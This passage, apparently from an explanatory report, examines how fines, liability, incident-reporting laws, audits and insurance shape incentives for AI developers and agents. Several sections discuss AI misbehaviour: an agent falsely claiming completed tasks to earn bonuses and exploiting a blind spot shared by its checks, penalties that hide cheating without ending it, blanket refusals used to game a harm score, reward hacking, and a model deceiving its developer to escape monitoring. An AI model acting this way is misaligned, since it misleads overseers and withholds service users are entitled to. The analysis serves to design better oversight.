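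A separate calculation shows how a fine that looks correct can make an employee too cautious. Let V be the value of a correct delivery, and suppose a defect does the same amount of damage. The employee receives a bonus of B × V for correct work and faces an expected fine of V for a defect. If q is the probability that the work is correct, delivering it pays when

q × B × V ≥ (1 − q) × V, or q ≥ 1 / (1 + B)

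This is the same confidence threshold as in Kalai and colleagues, with k = 1/B. Delivery is worthwhile for the firm and the employee together whenever q is at least 50 percent. But an employee with a 10 percent bonus needs q to be at least 91 percent, because they bear all of the damage and receive only a tenth of the value.

Xu and colleagues applied such rules to repairs the agent had already produced, assuming an inspection that is right 80 percent of the time. In the last column, each defect cancels out one correct delivery.

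| Delivery rule | Confidence needed | Correct per week | Defective per week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | None | 38.3 | 61.3 | −23.0 |
| Deliver if probably correct | 50% | 27.3 | 8.0 | 19.3 |
| Fine, with a 40% bonus | 71% | 19.4 | 2.9 | 16.5 |
| Fine, with a 10% bonus | 91% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

The rule with the fewest defects is far from the best. Raising the bonus from 10 to 40 percent lets through more defects, but it more than doubles the difference between the number of correct and defective deliveries. Repair quality is set to be the same in every row, so the rules differ only in which repairs are delivered.

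The paper also proves that a fine equal to the expected damage gives an employee the right incentive to check their work, assuming that nothing else the employee receives depends on how much they check. The paper acknowledges that a bonus for correct deliveries breaks this assumption.

In all these experiments, the researchers could look up the right answer, run a test or ask reviewers who had no part in the training. A developer who relies on the monitor that sets the penalty has no independent check. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) finds in a mathematical model that penalties on detected cheating can lower detections without ending the cheating.

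## Do AI liability and incident-reporting rules reward safer systems?

A law can make an AI developer pay in connection with harm in three ways. Under liability, the developer compensates the people its system has harmed. Under a harm-rate penalty, it pays a fine that rises with its measured harm rate. Under a reporting duty, it pays a fine if it fails to report an incident.

Suppose a developer's system causes ten serious incidents a year, each doing $2 million of damage, and better engineering would prevent five of them.

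| Rule | Cost with ten incidents | Cost with five | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for all the damage | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $500,000 fine for each recorded incident | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 million fine for each unreported incident, and the developer reports them all | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The same fine, but the developer hides four in ten and the regulator finds half of those | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |

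Becoming safer reduces reporting fines only for a dishonest developer, which could avoid these fines entirely by reporting its incidents and leaving the system as it is.

### What the AI laws fine

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or their own compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking their own published safety framework. These clauses do not penalize causing an incident, so a developer whose model contributed to a hundred deaths would owe nothing under them if it had followed its framework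 and reported the deaths on time.

New York's law has the same four grounds. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states, but the clauses that set these fines mention only large developers.

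Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty. The Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the EU has since amended the Act.

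| Law | Deadline for an ordinary report | Fine for not reporting | Fine for a high harm rate | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Up to $1 million | No | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | At most 15 days after awareness | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No | No |

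All three are therefore reporting duties. Both American laws preserve other legal remedies, so victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, although the RAISE Act gives them no new right to sue.

The fourth ground for a fine in the American laws comes closest to rewarding safety. A developer can be fined if it promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests. But the developer writes the promise, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Both laws limit this by listing subjects that the framework must cover, and New York's requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

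The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A legislative analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to cases of actual harm and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

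### Strict liability and negligence

A developer's legal incentive to prevent harm must therefore come mainly from liability. The standard model is set out by Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what the developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and D the damage if one occurs. Society's expected cost is

x + p(x) × D

and the best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible.

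Under *strict liability*, the developer pays D whenever its system causes an accident. Its expected cost then equals society's, so it chooses x*. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at x*, the developer again chooses x*, because spending less would expose it to damages and spending more would gain it nothing.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage and has a 16 percent chance of happening if the developer takes no care. Spending x million dollars on care reduces the chance to 16/(1 + x) percent. The total of care and expected damage is lowest, at $7 million, when the developer spends $3 million and the chance falls to 4 percent. A solvent developer spends that $3 million under either rule.

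Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they encourage a developer to use its system. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it would launch a product that brings in $5 million even though the launch costs society $7 million. Strict liability would stop that launch because the developer would have to pay for those accidents.

Under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe what the developer did. Shavell points out that courts leave any precaution they can't observe out of the standard of care, so negligence gives no reason to take it. For example, a court might be able to check whether a developer ran a safety test, but find it much harder to judge whether the developer chose its training data carefully.

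Strict liability is a charge per harm, in the terms used for the clinic, and the recorded share s is the share of damage for which victims win compensation. If victims of AI systems recover only half of their losses, the developer in the example spends $1.8 million on care instead of $3 million, which leaves a 5.7 percent chance of an accident.

### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. As with a capped penalty, the amount the utility pays for an accident stops rising once the harm reaches $100 million, so it may build a plant it shouldn't and then run it with too little care.

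The table applies Shavell's model to the developer above. As in the original, taking care requires effort but doesn't reduce the assets available to victims. The developer considers only average costs.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.0 million | 4% | $3.0 million | 4% |
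| $64 million | $2.2 million | 5% | $3.0 million | 4% |
| $36 million | $1.4 million | 6.7% | $3.0 million | 4% |
| $16 million | $0.6 million | 10% | $0.6 million | 10% |
| $4 million | None | 16% | None | 16% |

Strict liability gives a developer less incentive to take care once its assets are smaller than the damage it could cause. A negligence rule keeps its full effect until assets fall below $25 million, because meeting the standard removes liability entirely, while under strict liability the same care only slightly reduces the developer's chance of losing its assets. A developer with less than $25 million prefers to risk liability rather than meet the standard.

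Whether strict liability or negligence produces more care depends on the kind of care. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can produce more if care costs money. A developer near bankruptcy then pays for care partly with money that would otherwise go to victims, so care costs it less. The effect is small when accidents are unlikely. For a developer with $16 million in assets, it raises spending on care under strict liability from $0.60 million to $0.65 million.

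Even a developer that can pay in full may be unable to pass the incentive on to its staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, consider an employee who can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 to 1 percent by taking care that costs the employee $2,000. The employer's harshest punishment is to withhold a year's wages of $32,323. Taking care therefore saves the employee an average of only $970, which is 3 percent of those wages, so the employee doesn't do it. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, and the wage rises to $33,333 to compensate for the risk, taking care saves the employee an average of $4,000 and becomes worthwhile. The employer's liability should then fall by the amount of the fine, since otherwise the employer and employee would together pay more than the harm.

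### Can insurance repair this?

An insurer with enough money to cover the whole accident has a reason to care about all of the harm. If it bases the premium on the developer's precautions, the developer has to pay for expected harm in advance. In the example, full insurance for the developer with $16 million in assets would cost $10 million a year at its current level of care but only $4 million if it spent $3 million on care, so it would spend the $3 million.

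However, such a developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell describes an injurer with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would not otherwise bear. In this model, an injurer that cares only about average costs buys no cover.

Compulsory insurance can also fail if the insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes. The premium then doesn't depend on care, so a fully insured developer takes none, and the insurer has to charge $16 million, which is everything this developer has. Economists call this weakening of incentives *moral hazard*. Insurers usually limit it by making the customer bear part of the loss, but a judgment-proof developer may again be unable to pay that part.

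Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines whether insurance could make frontier AI safer despite moral hazard. Trout sees significant potential because insurers could correct several problems besides insolvency: AI companies are racing for market share, they underinvest in safety research that would also benefit their rivals, and their founders may be overconfident. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because companies already face some pressure from customers to avoid harming them.

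Trout does not expect the market to realise this potential by itself, and proposes a narrow legal mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. In Trout's view, a broad mandate covering routine harms would be worse, and the best insurer would be a specialised monopoly, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a *pure captive*, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

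Some evidence from other industries supports this approach. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem and showed that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply only formally or hide information to avoid liability. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

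Setting premiums is probably the hardest part of insuring AI developers against catastrophes. If a developer has never had a catastrophe, the insurer can't base the premium on its record and has to judge its precautions directly. If the insurer judges them badly, the developer will be rewarded for whatever the insurer checks, even if that doesn't make its systems safer. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims.

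### Why a count of incidents is not a harm rate

Incident reports could help insurers, courts and regulators, but a count alone is weak evidence about safety. If reported AI harms double in a year, Santoro observes, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or use may have doubled. Ruling out the last explanation requires knowing the number of uses.

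A developer with 100 incidents in 10 million uses has an incident rate of 1 in 100,000. A rival with 20 incidents in 1 million uses has a fifth as many incidents but twice the rate. A fine based on the number of incidents would fall mainly on the safer developer, and either could reduce its fine by serving fewer people.

California's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027, and New York will do the same a year later. Neither law requires these reports to include how often AI systems were used, so a reader who sees the total rise from two to four won't be able to tell whether AI has become more dangerous or was just used more.

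It can also be hard to decide what counts as a use. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting every output of the system, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital has 12 harmful events, 10,000 encounters, 60,000 decisions and 1.2 million outputs. Its harm rate is 0.12 percent per encounter, 0.02 percent per decision or 0.001 percent per output. If a penalty depended on the rate per output, the hospital could halve its rate by having the software produce another 1.2 million harmless background scores. This substitute action increases the denominator and doesn't require hiding any harms.

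### When reporting has a price

Once a report leads to a recall, a lawsuit or bad publicity, the developer has a reason not to file it. Let C be the cost of these consequences, F the fine for not reporting, and d the chance that the regulator finds a hidden incident. If a developer that is caught pays both C and F, reporting is cheaper when

C < d × (C + F), or F > C × (1 − d)/d

If an unreported incident has a one in five chance of discovery, the fine has to be more than four times what the consequences of reporting would cost the developer. California's $1 million maximum is enough only if those consequences cost less than $250,000. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations is enough only if they cost less than $750,000. Under the EU Act, a company with €1 billion in turnover faces a fine of up to €30 million, which is enough only if the consequences cost less than €7.5 million.

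According to Latham & Watkins, EU authorities may respond to an incident report within seven days with measures that include recalling the product or withdrawing it from the market. These measures may be necessary for safety, but they also make reporting more expensive for the company.

This calculation probably overstates the temptation to hide an incident. A company caught concealing a death could suffer far more damage than it would from the death itself, and a false statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation in both American states. Employees may also come forward, which raises d. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which lowers C but also prevents customers from using the reports to choose a safer developer.

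A developer can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California's 15-day reporting deadline begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that investigates few complaints will have few incidents to report. New York's deadline can also begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by never formally concluding that an incident occurred, but a developer that collects no facts could still avoid reporting.

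Honest reports can nevertheless make other penalties work better. In Gujarat, more accurate audits led factories to pollute less, although the penalties stayed the same. AI incident reports could have a similar effect if victims or regulators use them to hold developers responsible for harm. Without such a penalty, a reporting duty can help officials respond to danger, but it gives developers little financial reason to prevent the next incident.

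### A model in which fines work

The economic case for fines is stronger when developers can't hide anything. In October 2026, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider and the firms can both pay for safety training. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

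c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is the cost of the accidents that more data could prevent. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data is added. A larger fine for accidents raises b. When the firms do at least some of the training themselves, they choose

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where A measures how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of data. If β is 1 and larger fines double b, N rises by 41 percent and the chance of an accident falls by 29 percent. The incentive grows more slowly than the fine, but it does grow.

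A minimum safety level for the finished product also works in this model. It changes nothing if the firms already exceed it, and raises investment if they don't. Both policies reduce profits, however, so firms may adopt AI more slowly or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy also finds that competition between the firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture everything the firms gain from a safer model. A public subsidy for the provider's safety work could correct this.

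These results depend on accidents falling predictably as safety data increases, and on perfect enforcement of the safety rules, so that firms cannot avoid the fine by hiding accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, which rules out over-refusal as an easy way to lower the accident rate.

Adding concealment to the model can remove the effect of the fine. If firms could hide accidents at the logarithmic cost used earlier for the clinic, and the fine were high enough to make hiding worthwhile, each would choose N = βK/λ, where K sets the cost of hiding. This choice does not depend on the fine. Tsoy's conclusion is therefore most convincing for accidents that outsiders can see, such as a chatbot's false promise to a customer who then complains.

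### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less favourable result about minimum standards. They also study a general-purpose provider and a specialist firm that adapts the provider's model, but the two share revenue in fixed proportions. The provider moves first, knowing that the specialist will have to meet the standard.

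The mechanism is easiest to see in a version of their model that includes only safety. In that version, a product with safety level S earns revenue of S, which the two companies split equally, and raising safety by d costs either company d².

| Minimum safety rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
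| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 for the provider and 0.6 for the finished product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, but setting a minimum of 0.4 makes it less safe. The minimum allows the provider to stop investing, since the specialist must now do enough work to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in the market.

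Stronger rules for both companies can raise safety and profits together, as in the third row. Each company would like the other to do more of the safety work, and the rules assure each that the other will contribute. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs throughout a broad class of games with quadratic costs, but only when the minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

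In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum has no such effect. Tsoy says the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues represent costs differently and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining seems especially important, because a provider guaranteed half the revenue can leave the work to its customer, whereas one that negotiates its fee after investing may be paid less for a less safe system. Which model fits better may therefore depend on the contract. In both models, the regulator can also enforce a minimum on safety itself, which avoids the measurement problem that leads regulators to use harm rates.

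### Self-driving cars

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist", because regulators can count both crashes and miles. Crashes are also harder to hide than bad chatbot answers, so a harm-rate penalty should be more likely to work for self-driving cars than for other AI systems.

But some miles are much harder than others. Imagine a company whose cars have 1 crash per million miles on quiet suburban roads and 5 on busy city streets. Testers also record *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Suppose there are 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the suburbs and 1 per 1,000 in the city. The company drives 10 million miles a year.

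| What the company does | Suburban miles | City miles | Crashes per million miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 5 million | 5 million | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| Halves every rate with better software | 5 million | 5 million | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| Moves to easier roads with the same software | 9 million | 1 million | 1.4 | 0.19 |

Choosing easier roads improves both measures more than halving the danger on every road would. Under a penalty on crashes per mile, the company would therefore lower its penalty more by leaving the city than by making its cars twice as safe, just as the clinic could lower its fine by turning away risky patients.

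The company's cars crash less often after the move, but someone still has to make the city trips. Suppose human drivers take them over, and that these drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the city and 1.2 in the suburbs. If the company trades 4 million city miles for 4 million of the human drivers' suburban miles, total crashes rise by about three a year, while the company's crash rate falls by more than half.

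Disengagements have another weakness as a measure of harm, because a driver who takes over early may be preventing a crash. Suppose drivers take over 100 times and prevent five crashes. If their employer tells them to wait until they are sure of the danger, they might take over 40 times and prevent four. Disengagements would fall by 60 percent, but there would be one more crash. Rules California adopted in 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. These reports can help engineers find faults, but penalizing companies for the total would give them a reason to discourage drivers from taking over early.

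A regulator could remove much of the advantage of driving on easier roads by calculating a separate crash rate for each type of road and combining the rates in fixed proportions. With equal weights for suburb and city, the rate for the company that moved to easier roads would return to 3.0 crashes per million miles, while the rate for the company with better software would stay at 1.5. Companies could still drive in better weather or at quieter hours on each type of road, and dividing the data further to account for these conditions would leave fewer crashes to compare in each group. By the approximation used earlier, a regulator already needs about 16 million miles from each company to tell a rate of 3 crashes per million miles from 1.5, even if both drive on identical roads.

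## What else can a penalty be tied to?

Even if a regulator uses a separate crash rate for each type of road, the penalty still depends on recorded harm. The incentive from such a penalty is F × s × |h′|, where F is the fine, s is the share of harm that gets recorded, and |h′| is the size of the effect of quality on harm. The regulator can try to increase one of these factors, or it can require precautions before any harm occurs.

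### Required precautions

Suppose a regulator fines clinics for skipping a surgical checklist, whether or not a patient is harmed. The fine then depends on what the clinic did, so neither s nor luck affects the incentive. Even a clinic too poor to pay for the harm it might cause has to comply if the regulator can close it for refusing.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published 1984) lists four considerations that decide whether rules that require precautions work better than liability: how much the regulator and the injurer each know about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell argues that existing law broadly fits this theory, with such rules concentrated on hazards to health and the environment. That fit doesn't show that the required precautions reduced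 harm.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) sets out a formal model of the trade-off between regulation and liability. Each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how risk is spread across parties, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a party of average risk, which means safer parties spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Under liability, each party adjusts its care to its own risk, but it considers only the harm it expects to pay for.

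The developers in the earlier example reduce the chance of an accident to 16/(1 + x) percent by spending x million dollars on care. Suppose an accident would do $25 million of damage at half of these developers and $175 million at the other half. Ideally, each developer in the first group would spend $1 million and each in the second $4.3 million. The table gives the average cost per developer, including both care and expected damage, in millions of dollars.

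| Share of damage that developers pay for | Liability alone | Best single standard alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Half | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| A quarter | 8.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When developers pay for half of the damage, the best policy combines liability with a standard that requires them to spend at least $1 million. Without liability, the best standard would be $3 million. It should be lower with liability because liability already leads the more dangerous developers to spend $2.7 million, so a higher standard would mostly burden the safer ones. When developers pay for only a quarter of the damage, liability is too weak to improve on the standard alone.

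A standard can also correct a mistake about risk that no fine on harm can correct. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties don't. A developer that expects an accident to cost $36 million will spend $1.4 million on care, even if the regulator knows from other companies' accidents that the true cost is $100 million and the right spending is $3 million.

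Shavell's model treats care as a single quantity that the regulator can observe. In practice, inspectors can't see some parts of care, and a rule on the visible parts can draw effort away from the rest, as in the multitask model. A surgical team can tick every box on the checklist without reading it aloud, and the completed checklist is then another proxy for care.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that AI rules on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing may amount to "window dressing" if compliance doesn't reduce the harm they target. A licence to run a language model reduces the risk of biological weapons only if attackers are held back by a lack of access to models, rather than to laboratories or materials. A required precaution is therefore most promising when trials have shown that it prevents harm and when doing it for show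 saves little money or effort.

### Using more than one signal

A regulator can keep its measure of harm and add other measures. The economist Bengt Holmstrom showed in 1979 that an employer should base pay on any signal that carries information about effort beyond the signals already in use, a result called the *informativeness principle*. A signal y adds no information about effort to the harm rate m only if, for each value of m, the probability of y is the same whatever the agent's effort.

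An extra signal, such as the regional average harm rate, can help even if the clinic's effort doesn't affect it. Suppose luck gives a clinic's harm rate a variance of 4, and 3 of this comes from the severity of the winter flu season, which affects every clinic in the region equally. Subtracting the regional average from the clinic's rate removes the effect of the flu and leaves a variance of 1. In the pay formula that Mehta uses for teachers, with the same aversion to risk as before, the best share of measured output then rises from one third to two thirds.

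The principle therefore helps where an employer or regulator has weakened the incentive because the measure is noisy. It does little for a clinic that doesn't mind risk and already pays a fixed charge per harm. It also assumes that signals stay equally informative once penalties depend on them. A clinic can't influence the flu season, but if a regulator starts to score patient surveys, staff can choose which patients receive them.

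### Independent checks and shared blind spots

More signals can also make cheating harder. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models an AI agent that receives a bonus for each task it claims to have completed. Several checks examine each claim, and check k catches a false one with probability sₖ. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a false claim passes all of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

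Three independent checks that each catch 80 percent of false claims together miss only 0.8 percent. Combining checks raises the chance of detection, which plays the same role in the clinic's incentive as the recorded share s.

Su presents the product as a limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, but the proof shows only that it limits how often a false claim passes the checks. If an agent makes 100 claims, 90 of them false, and the checks miss a tenth of the false ones, the agent collects bonuses for 9 false claims and 10 true ones, so nearly half of the bonuses are for false claims. How often the agent lies depends on what it loses when it is caught. If it only forfeits the bonus, it loses nothing by trying. By the same arithmetic as for hidden incidents, a single check that catches 80 percent of false claims deters lying if the fine exceeds a quarter of the bonus. With three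 such checks, each independent of the others, a fine of 1 percent of the bonus is enough.

Whether the checks fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose each check still catches 80 percent of false claims, but all of them miss the same tenth of those claims, perhaps because they all rely on the clinic's own notes. The checks fail independently on the other nine tenths.

| Number of checks | False claims missed if checks are independent | False claims missed with a shared blind spot |
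|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

With three checks, the regulator would underestimate the misses more than twelvefold. Testing each check separately would not reveal the error, because each does catch 80 percent. The table also assumes that the clinic doesn't know about the blind spot. Once it finds out, it can make all of its false claims there, and every one will pass. A fourth reading of the clinic's notes would add almost nothing, but calling a sample of patients could help a great deal, even if it caught far fewer than 80 percent.

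Su acknowledges that the result fails if the agent can influence which check it faces, and recommends auditing randomly chosen claims. The tests provide little evidence that using several checks helps. In Su's simulation, replacing the review's several measures with one raised the share of false claims only from 11.5 to 11.7 percent. In an experiment with real language models, at most 1.7 percent of tasks involved a false claim of success, so extra checks had almost no cheating to catch.

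### Where to audit and how to pay the auditor

An audit raises s directly, as it did at the factories in Gujarat. Auditors have limited time, and they can add the most cases to the record where the most cases are missing, which may not be where harm is largest. Suppose a hospital has 30 avoidable deaths a year, with 95 percent on record, and 20 infections, with half on record. A perfect audit of deaths would add one or two cases, while a perfect audit of infections would add ten.

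*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves a version of this point for AI audits that use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. The auditor has a limited privacy budget, and using more of it on one statistic makes that statistic more accurate. The auditor also divides up its capacity for follow-up investigations. The developer sees this plan and then chooses where to reduce harm, weighing the cost of doing so against its exposure, which is the remaining harm multiplied by the share of follow-up capacity and the accuracy of the statistic.

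In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and equally important, but one is easier to measure. Auditing in proportion to harm would split everything evenly between them. The auditor does better by moving some privacy budget to the harm that is harder to measure, because extra accuracy helps more there. But with follow-up split evenly, the best reallocation reduces their objective, which is roughly the harm the audit misses, by only about half a percent.

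The choice matters more when some harms are more important than others. In another example, one of three harms matters three times as much as each of the others. When the auditor concentrates on it, the developer reduces that harm by 18 percent but lets the other two rise by 14 percent each. Total harm rises by 3 percent, but harm weighted by importance falls by 5 percent. In simulations with unequal importance, a plan that anticipated the developer's response scored 13 to 20 percent better than one that only followed the weights.

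These results come from a model in which the developer can't conceal harm or tamper with the statistics. Burnat and Davidson have not tested whether real developers shift their effort in this way. A regulator can still apply the main lesson by asking both how much harm there is and how much an extra hour of auditing would change the developer's behaviour.

The auditor needs an incentive too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must hire one. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies observe this before deciding whether to cut corners. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to give them a reason to invest. If good detection deters companies from cutting corners, a regulator that invests in it catches nobody and earns nothing.

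Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose good detection costs a regulator $1 million. If the government discovers every miss, any payment above $1 million makes the investment worthwhile. If it discovers only one miss in five, a careless regulator keeps the payment four times out of five, so the payment has to exceed $5 million. The scheme therefore works only if someone checks the regulators, as the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors. Bova and colleagues add that overly generous payments can lead to overregulation, which slows companies even where the risk is low.

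### Reports that carry no punishment

Regulators can also get better records by promising not to punish the people who report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots.

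The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

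Protection removes most of the AI developer's reason to hide incidents, and in aviation the waiver even benefits the person who files a report. But the regulator can't fine people for what they report, because they would stop reporting. Aviation handles this by treating accidents and near misses differently. Accidents can still lead to penalties because they are hard to hide, while near misses, which would otherwise go unreported, are used only for learning.

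The evidence that reporting makes flying safer consists mostly of cases in which reports exposed hazards that officials then fixed. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same decades, so it's impossible to tell from the trend how much reporting contributed. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, since it rises when pilots become more willing to file.

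Guha and colleagues favour adverse-event reporting for AI because regulators know too little about emerging risks. Protection for those who report may achieve less in AI than in aviation. A pilot who learns of a hazard has a strong personal reason to avoid it, but an AI company that learns of a fault harming only other people may not fix it unless it also faces liability or a fine.

### Charging for total harm and for withheld service

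Some problems come from the penalty schedule, not the record of harms. Charging for each harm, instead of fining a rate above a threshold, avoids ranges where a change in the rate doesn't change the fine. It also removes the reward for padding the number of cases to lower the rate.

A clinic can still reduce its total harm by turning patients away. The regulator can discourage this by penalizing withheld service too. In the earlier example, an AI model receives 1,000 requests and gives harmful answers to 5 percent of them. The developer could subtract 1 point for each harmful answer and w points for each refusal.

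| What the model does | Harmful answers | Refusals | Penalty if w = 0 | Penalty if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gives better answers | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Declines half at random | 25 | 500 | 25 | 75 |
| Declines the 100 riskiest | 25 | 100 | 25 | 35 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Without a penalty for refusals, the model scores best by declining everything. With a penalty of 0.1 points per refusal, it scores best by improving its answers, though declining the 100 riskiest requests still scores better than answering everything. If the penalty is w, refusing improves the score only when the chance of harm is above w. The penalty should therefore reflect the value of the sound answer the user loses, relative to the damage from a harmful one.

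OpenAI's safe-completion reward applies a similar idea by giving very little credit for a bare refusal. With it, answers became more helpful without becoming less safe. The weakness is that an agent can meet the requirement without providing useful service. A clinic can accept a risky patient and schedule the operation for next year, and a model can give a vague reply that no grader counts as a refusal. Somebody then has to measure how useful the service was, and that measure can also become a poor guide to actual usefulness.

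### Training against many plausible proxies

An AI developer can also stop relying on a single reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a policy that behaves acceptably and a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on that policy's behaviour. Many rewards have that correlation with the proxy, so the method trains a new policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest score.

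With all rewards scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original policy, the new policy's guaranteed improvement in true reward is

r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(D − u²)

Here u is the gain in the proxy reward, and D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the original's. Suppose training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations with a divergence of 8. If r is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.93. If r is 0.5, it could fall by as much as 0.73. With these values of u and D, an improvement is guaranteed only when r is above 0.71. The guarantee addresses extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't cover actions that the original policy never took, since the correlation provides no information about them.

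Liu and colleagues compared this approach with ORPO on five simulated tasks. ORPO is an earlier method that trains on one proxy and penalises moving away from the original policy. In the table, zero is the original policy's score, and "worst case" is the score under the least favourable reward with the assumed correlation.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
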